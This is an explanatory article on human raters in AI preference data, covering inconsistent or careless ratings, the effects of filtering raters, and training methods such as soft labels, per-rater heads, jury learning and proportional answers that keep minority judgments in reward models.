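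Even an attentive rater may have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, which found that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question again. They distinguish four kinds of rating. A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no preference but has to enter something. A **constructed preference** is one that the rater forms on the spot, so it depends on what comes to mind. A **measurement artifact** comes from a problem with the task, such as a confusing scale or an unread response. A **genuine preference** reflects the rater's real values or tastes, even if they are not fully settled.

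To look for these in PRISM, the researchers searched for cases in which the same person had scored exactly the same prompt and response from the same AI model at least 15 points apart. They found 44 and classified them by reading the exchanges:

| Kind of rating | Cases | Example | Scores from one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with a friendly greeting | 10, 50, 100 |
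| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A response that only repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An AI agreeing with a political statement about insurrection | 63, 85 |

One proposal is to train on genuine preferences and to exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight. Under this proposal, developers should improve the question when preferences are constructed, and fix the task or screen the raters when responses are artifacts.

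The researchers looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the table does not show how common non-attitudes are in general. The categories are also their interpretation. They assigned all 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk to non-attitudes because they could not imagine a real preference about such exchanges. But the person who scored "Hello" may have been careless, or may have judged the greeting in the context of different conversations.

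A second test used *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered different only in wording. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a similar request in different technical language.

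Carelessness does not fully explain why raters scored supposedly equivalent prompts differently. Random slips would mostly cancel out, but the first reactor prompt scored 15 points higher on average, so its wording probably sounded more dangerous to many people. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some raters may have seen a real difference.

In four other pairs, one prompt was supposed to be clearly more harmful, but raters scored the other more than 15 points higher in 7.9% of 392 comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention cannot explain all the inconsistency, since it persisted among people who passed attention checks.

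Consistency tests also miss people who consistently interpret a vague word such as "helpful" in their own way. Finding this problem requires interviews or comparisons between groups. Clearer instructions are a better solution than removing anyone.

### When filtering changes the verdict

Ghafouri and colleagues also measured the effect of removing inconsistent raters. In PluriHarms, raters with higher inconsistency scores judged prompts less harmful (r = −0.65), and the more consistent half gave scores 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters, in which a majority decided whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters, which doesn't require measuring agreement, flipped the verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

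The size of the effect is uncertain. The paper's appendix lists 17 flipped verdicts when panels came only from the more consistent half of raters, and 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. It does not explain how these counts produce 18.6%. If the percentage combines both, removing the inconsistent raters accounts for only about 11 percentage points of it. The filter also removed half the pool, far more raters than a developer would normally consider careless.

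Whether the change is a correction depends on what the inconsistency score measures. PluriHarms raters did not see the same prompt twice, so the researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy. They then compared how much a person's scores varied within a theme with how much they varied across random groups of prompts:

inconsistency = variance within a theme / average variance in random groups of the same size

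A score near 1 means that knowing the theme does not help predict the person's ratings. But people can get a high score by noticing differences between prompts on the same theme. Suppose two raters each judge five prompts about self-injury and five ordinary ones. The first gives 90 to every self-injury prompt and 10 to the rest, for an inconsistency score of 0 and an average harm rating of 50. The second gives 90 only to the two prompts that ask for dangerous instructions and 10 to everything else, including three questions about prevention. This rater has an inconsistency score of about 1.7 and an average harm rating of 26. The second rater looks less consistent and more lenient, but may have read the prompts more carefully.

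Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that unstable judgments make the data too permissive. But the filter might instead favor people who react to a prompt's topic over people who react to its details. If so, it adds a bias, and a model trained on the filtered data might refuse more legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

Looking separately at clearly dangerous and clearly harmless prompts could help distinguish careless raters from lenient ones. Random answers tend toward the middle of the scale, so careless raters should score dangerous prompts too low and harmless ones too high. Lenient raters should give lower scores to both. The published averages do not separate these cases, so they do not show that the stricter verdicts are more accurate.

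Checking the pool's demographics would probably not reveal the shift, because characteristics such as age, income and politics explained almost none of the inconsistency. The researchers did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

### A workable order of checks

No single test is reliable enough to justify removing someone automatically. Developers can begin with the checks that cost honest raters least:

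1. Clarify the instructions and offer an "unsure" option. If many people fail the same item, fix the item first.
2. Delete individual ratings that came too fast for anyone to have read the responses, but keep the rater's other work.
3. Look for people who give the same answer to everything, and use attention checks with different correct answers.
4. Repeat some clear items for raters with enough work to test, swapping the order of the responses.
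5. Have a person review anyone who fails at least two different kinds of check.
6. Limit how many raters can be removed, and compare the results with and without them.

Repeating items works best in long assignments. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, but even at 8%, a rater needs about 190 items to reach 15 repeats. Someone who judges only 50 images, as in DIVE, would see four repeats. Attention checks and written reasons are more useful for assignments that short.

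Capping removals at 5% of raters is a reasonable starting point, since agreement filters worked best when they removed fewer than that. In a pool of 60, the cap would allow three removals, while the coherence filter and its related rules removed 31. When half the pool fails a check, the developer should consider whether the question is flawed before blaming the raters. Some pools contain far more than 5% spammers, and the cap would leave many of them in. Developers can reasonably exempt clear fraud from the cap, such as one person using several accounts.

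Reviewers should see the rater's timing, repeated answers and comments, but not the majority's answers. Otherwise they may treat disagreement as further evidence of carelessness. Asking borderline raters to explain a few answers also helps reviewers decide. The developer should keep the removed ratings so others can check whether the reviewers mainly excluded one point of view.

This review resembles an electoral exemption for minority parties, except that it can also protect people who are a minority only in their opinions. As with the exemption, a drawback is that someone in authority decides who deserves protection. A reviewer who finds Dov's opinions absurd may conclude that he wasn't paying attention, so the reviewer should check only whether his reasons refer to what is in the responses, not whether they are convincing.

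## How can a trained model take account of minority judgments?

Suppose the reviewer decides to keep Dov. On one pair of responses, eight of ten raters prefer A, while Dov and one other rater prefer B. A majority label would leave out the two ratings for B, and training on every comparison separately helps little in practice. Researchers have proposed several other ways to use such ratings.

### Soft labels

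A soft label records the share of raters who gave each answer, here 80% for A and 20% for B. If the model predicts A with probability p, the training penalty is

penalty = −0.8 ln p − 0.2 ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest at p = 0.8, so training does not push the model to be more certain than the raters were, whereas training on a majority label would.

A system that has to choose one answer will still choose A, because 80% is more than half. Soft labels help the minority only if the developer uses the other 20%, for example by sending closely divided items to a person.

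Datasets with one rater per pair have no split to record. For these, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked an AI model to judge each pair ten times and turned the votes into a margin:

margin = |votes for A − 5| / 5

A reward model can be trained with a margin that depends on how strongly raters agree. The margin is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.6 when eight of ten votes go to A, and 0 for an even split. During training, the model has to score the chosen response higher by this margin, so unanimous pairs push scores further apart than disputed ones. On 106 test pairs whose prompts had several acceptable answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and estimated public preferences rose from 0.57 to 0.63.

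The evidence is thin because the test had only 150 pairs, and three people guessed how ten others would vote. The method also assumes that an AI model's varying answers resemble disagreement among people, and Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for this is mixed. If the model never gives Dov's answer, the method still misses his view.

### One prediction head per rater

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) train one model to predict each rater's answers separately. A shared language model turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small layer for each rater, called a head, turns those numbers into that person's likely answer. Each head learns only from its rater's answers, while the shared model learns from everyone's. In the example, eight heads should predict A and two should predict B. The heads can also predict answers for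 pairs that none of the ten raters has seen.

One test of this method used 27,665 social media posts that 18 raters had checked for hate speech. A majority vote among the heads predicted the raters' majority with an F1 score of 59.5, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on majority labels. The F1 score penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. On a second dataset, with 82 raters and six emotions, the heads did better on only two emotions. With only the 53 raters who had more than 1,000 ratings each, the heads did better on four, although the ranges of results still overlapped.

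The heads also show where raters are likely to disagree. The researchers multiplied the share of heads on one side by the share on the other, which gives 0.16 for an 80/20 split and at most 0.25. On the hate speech data, this product averaged 0.05 when the majority prediction was right and 0.17 when it was wrong. A developer could therefore have a person check items like the one in the example.

However, A still wins if the heads simply vote. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest using only the best-performing heads when some raters supplied little data, but they warn that choosing heads to predict the majority better could exclude dissenting ones. Excluding those heads would apply an agreement cut-off inside the model.

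### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer decide whose predicted answers count. The system predicts each rater's answer from the text, that person's other ratings and self-reported traits such as gender, race and politics. The developer assigns the seats on a jury, typically 12, to different groups. The system then draws many juries with that makeup, averages the predicted answers within each, and reports the median of those averages.

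Suppose the raters who prefer B all belong to a group that makes up 20% of the pool. If the jury mirrors the pool, they get two or three seats and the jury chooses A. If the developer gives them seven seats, perhaps because the response is about their group, the jury chooses B. The system can also calculate the smallest change in seats that would reverse a verdict.

The researchers used 107,620 online comments that raters had scored for toxicity from 0 to 4. A standard model's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 points on average, and jury learning reduced this to 0.61. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. The team then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 usable designs had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data. They changed 14% of the classifications, but this does not show that the new classifications were better.

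### Reward models that output a distribution

A standard reward model gives each response a single score. Zhang and colleagues trained one that gives each response an average and a standard deviation, which describe a bell curve of possible opinions.

Modeling the spread of raters' preferences as well as the average distinguishes cases that a single score gap would treat as the same. If A's lead over B averages 0.84 points with a standard deviation of 1, 80% of raters prefer A, and about 1% prefer B by at least 1.5 points. If the lead averages 2.52 points with a standard deviation of 3, 80% still prefer A, but about 9% prefer B by at least 1.5 points. To learn this difference, the model must be trained on graded ratings such as "slightly better" and "much better".

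The new model identified the preferred response about as often as a standard one and was better at finding disputes. Given one strongly disputed pair and one that was not, it ranked the disputed pair as more divisive 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. Standard models trained on the same data did so 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than chance. A version that predicted how many raters would give each score reached 65% on HelpSteer2. Developers can use these rankings to set disputed pairs aside, but they still have to decide what the assistant should do with them.

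### Training for the worst-off group

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, judges a model by how well it serves its least satisfied group. Suppose the two groups in the example value the responses as follows:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (80%) | 4 | 3 |
| Minority (20%) | 0 | 3 |
| Average over all people | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Worst-off group | 0 | 3 |

Training for the highest average score favors A, but training for the worst-off group favors B, which scores one point lower than A with the majority and three points higher with the minority.

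*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows why this result is fragile. Comparisons reveal only the difference between a person's scores. If we add 5 to both of the minority's scores, they become 5 and 8, which predict exactly the same choices. But the lowest scores are now 4 for A and 3 for B, so A wins. The change raises both responses' averages equally, so their order stays the same. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages give a stable answer. To use the worst-off rule, developers would need other evidence that puts the groups on a common scale, such as answers to direct questions about how satisfied people are.

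Developers cannot determine the average from anonymous comparisons either, but Shirali and colleagues show that they can partly correct for this if they know which pairs of comparisons came from the same person. If every type of user answers every pair, an exact solution exists even for methods that skip the reward model. But such a solution can use only the pairs on which all types agree, so it would discard the 80/20 pair. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids this but requires more resources.

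### Proportional answers

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* instead has the assistant vary its answers, so that if 80% of people prefer A and 20% prefer B, it gives A about 80% of the time and B about 20%. The method finds each response's lowest win rate against any rival, which is an upper limit on the share of people who rank that response first. It then divides each limit by the sum of the limits to get the probability of giving that response. With only two responses, the limits are 0.8 and 0.2, which already sum to 1, so the probabilities match the split exactly.

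With more than two responses, the match is only approximate. Suppose everyone ranks a third response, C, second. C wins only 20% of its comparisons with A, so the limits are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 1.2. The assistant gives A 67% of the time and B and C 17% each, although C is nobody's first choice. No method that uses only anonymous comparisons can always avoid such errors, because different populations can produce the same comparisons.

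Making recommendations proportional also makes them less popular. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies, standard RLHF recommended movies that people preferred to a random one 78% of the time, but at least one movie's supporters got none of the recommendations. The proportional method gave every movie at least 49% of its fair share, but its win rate was 60%. When a small language model was trained with the proportional method on made-up preferences among ten colors, the worst-served group got only 9% of its fair share, compared with almost nothing under standard training. The researchers also proved that no method can both guarantee minorities a share and always choose a response that beats every rival by majority vote.

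### What developers need to know about raters

| Method | Ratings | Information about raters |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Several per item | None |
| One head per rater | Many per person | An anonymous ID |
| Jury learning | A few per item and at least 20 per person in the original test | An ID and self-reported traits |
| Distribution of scores | Several graded ratings per pair | None |
| Worst-off group | Comparisons from every group | Group membership, known or inferred |
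| Proportional answers | Comparisons among all the responses to a prompt | None |

Datasets that contain only majority labels support none of these methods.

### Do the methods work on disputed items?

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* compared three ways of training a language model on HateXplain's social media posts:

| Training | Accuracy on agreed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts |
|---|---|---|
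| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% |
| One head per rater | 82.6% | 54.5% |

Soft labels made no significant difference, and the heads widened the gap from 22 points to 28. On disputed posts labeled "offensive", the heads' accuracy was 24.5%, compared with 45.4% for majority labels. However, their average confidence in mistakes on the border between hateful and offensive was lower, at 50% compared with 71%.

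Carelessness probably does not explain most of these disputes, since raters who disagreed often highlighted the same words. But with only three raters per post, a rater who disagreed with the other two may still have misread a particular post.

The small panels also make the drop in accuracy look worse than it is, because the study seems to count the majority label as the correct answer. Suppose 80% of people would call a post hateful and 20% would call it offensive. When three random raters split two to one, the majority label matches the larger group's view only 80% of the time. When all three agree, their label matches it 98% of the time. Even a model that always predicted the larger group's view would therefore score 18 points lower on disputed posts than on unanimous ones.

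This scoring also counts a correct prediction of the dissenter's answer as a mistake. The study's figures for disputed posts are more relevant to minorities. About 31% of predictions matched a minority rater when the model used soft labels or heads, compared with 29% when it used majority labels. The researchers averaged the heads' predictions, which they admit can hide the minority view again. If eight heads give A a 90% chance and two give it 10%, the average is 74%. They could not test jury learning because HateXplain has no information on raters' backgrounds.

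In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of averaging by checking predictions for each person. They tested 15 algorithms on 46 datasets, and the algorithms' predictions were less accurate for people who disagreed more with others. For each additional standard deviation of disagreement, the average squared error rose by 0.025 on a scale where 1 is the square of the full rating range. The result held when they left out any one family of algorithms.

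The number of ratings a person had supplied made no significant difference, which is surprising because the heads in the emotion data seemed to do better without raters who had supplied few. This suggests that collecting more ratings from Dov might not make him as predictable as Ana. But Carla's coin tosses would produce the same pattern, because random answers disagree with other people's and are unpredictable. The study did not separate careless raters from dissenting ones, so some of the extra error may come from carelessness.

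### Effects on a model's behavior

Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, measured how finished models behave. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses to prompts about gender. They then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways:

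| Handling of disagreement | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use one rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority vote did. Some of this advantage may come from having more data. The full set had 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 items. Raters disagreed on roughly 85% of those items, so the unanimous set probably had only about 260.

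Averaging the ratings beat using one rater's answer, and the amount of data does not explain the difference because both methods leave one label per item. Averaging preserves some influence for dissenters, but it also cancels out individual mistakes. The experiment therefore supports using all the ratings, but it does not show that the minority's views caused the improvement.

The choice of raters had a smaller effect. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was similar. An AI model scored all the outputs, and its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time.

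### When one answer has to do

One objection to representing minorities is that an assistant often has to give a single answer. If 20% of raters believe a wrong date, nobody benefits from an assistant that gives that date 20% of the time. Shirali and colleagues also note that a single policy is necessary when the system cannot identify the type of user, and may be preferable when a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than personal taste.

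The objection is much weaker for open-ended requests. An assistant can ask whether the user wants a short or a long answer, or present two reasonable views. Raters could also mark every response they find acceptable, much as a spare vote records a second choice. Developers could then find the response that the fewest raters reject.

Current tests discourage some of these solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner on 74% of the MultiPref pairs that raters disagreed on, about as often as on pairs they agreed on. They also found six cases in a public benchmark where a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and it lost five. Developers who want high benchmark scores therefore have a reason to train assistants that commit to one interpretation.

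### Harmful views and organized groups

Some minority preferences are harmful. If 20% of raters wanted an assistant to explain how to stalk someone, a proportional method would make it do so about 20% of the time. Developers can prevent this by ruling out dangerous responses first and applying the method only to the rest. Someone then has to decide what counts as dangerous, and raters often disagree about when an assistant should refuse.

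Majority labels do not reliably keep harmful views out of a model either, since a harmful view can be popular. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, keeping dissenting ratings made models less toxic than using majority vote did, although the experiment covered only one kind of content. The risk of harmful views is a good reason to limit what an assistant may do, but not to delete dissenting ratings.

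A small group could also coordinate its ratings to exploit any protection it gets. In simulations, saboteurs broke the Community Notes filter once they made up about 12% of raters, and a rule that favors small groups might make such attacks easier. Worst-off training looks especially vulnerable, because a group of any size can gain by exaggerating its dissatisfaction.

Proportional methods resist lying better. In the example with three responses, B's supporters can eliminate C by falsely ranking A above it, which raises B's share from 17% to 20%, but no lie can raise it further. In general, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* guarantees only that 20% of raters cannot push their favorite's share above 60%. In the movie test, lying raised a group's share by an average of 6 percentage points under standard RLHF and by less than 0.1 points under a version of the proportional method that leaned slightly toward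 the majority.

These limits assume that each person counts once. Someone who controls many accounts can appear to be a large group, so developers also need to check who their raters are.

### Crude labels and privacy

Demographic labels are a weak guide to what a particular person thinks. When Gordon and colleagues gave their model raters' group memberships, its average error fell from 0.90 to 0.81. Adding information about individuals reduced it to 0.61, so group labels accounted for less than a third of the total improvement. A jury seat for a Black woman therefore represents one person's predicted opinion, and another Black woman might vote differently. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest grouping raters by how they rate, which requires no demographic information.

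Modeling individuals avoids the problem of crude labels but makes the privacy problem worse. A head trained on someone's reactions to hate speech is a record of that person's sensitivities, and in a small pool others may be able to identify the person. Anonymous IDs and informed consent reduce this risk but do not remove it. Soft labels and proportional methods avoid it because they do not need to link a person's ratings to one another, but they cannot show how strongly each group feels. Developers who use them to protect raters' privacy therefore learn less about what the minority stands to lose.

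Recruiting more raters from the affected groups would reduce the need for predictions, but it would also expose more people to abuse aimed at their own community. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* warns that these raters have to read slurs and threats repeatedly, and it recommends fair pay, clear warnings, voluntary participation and mental health support.
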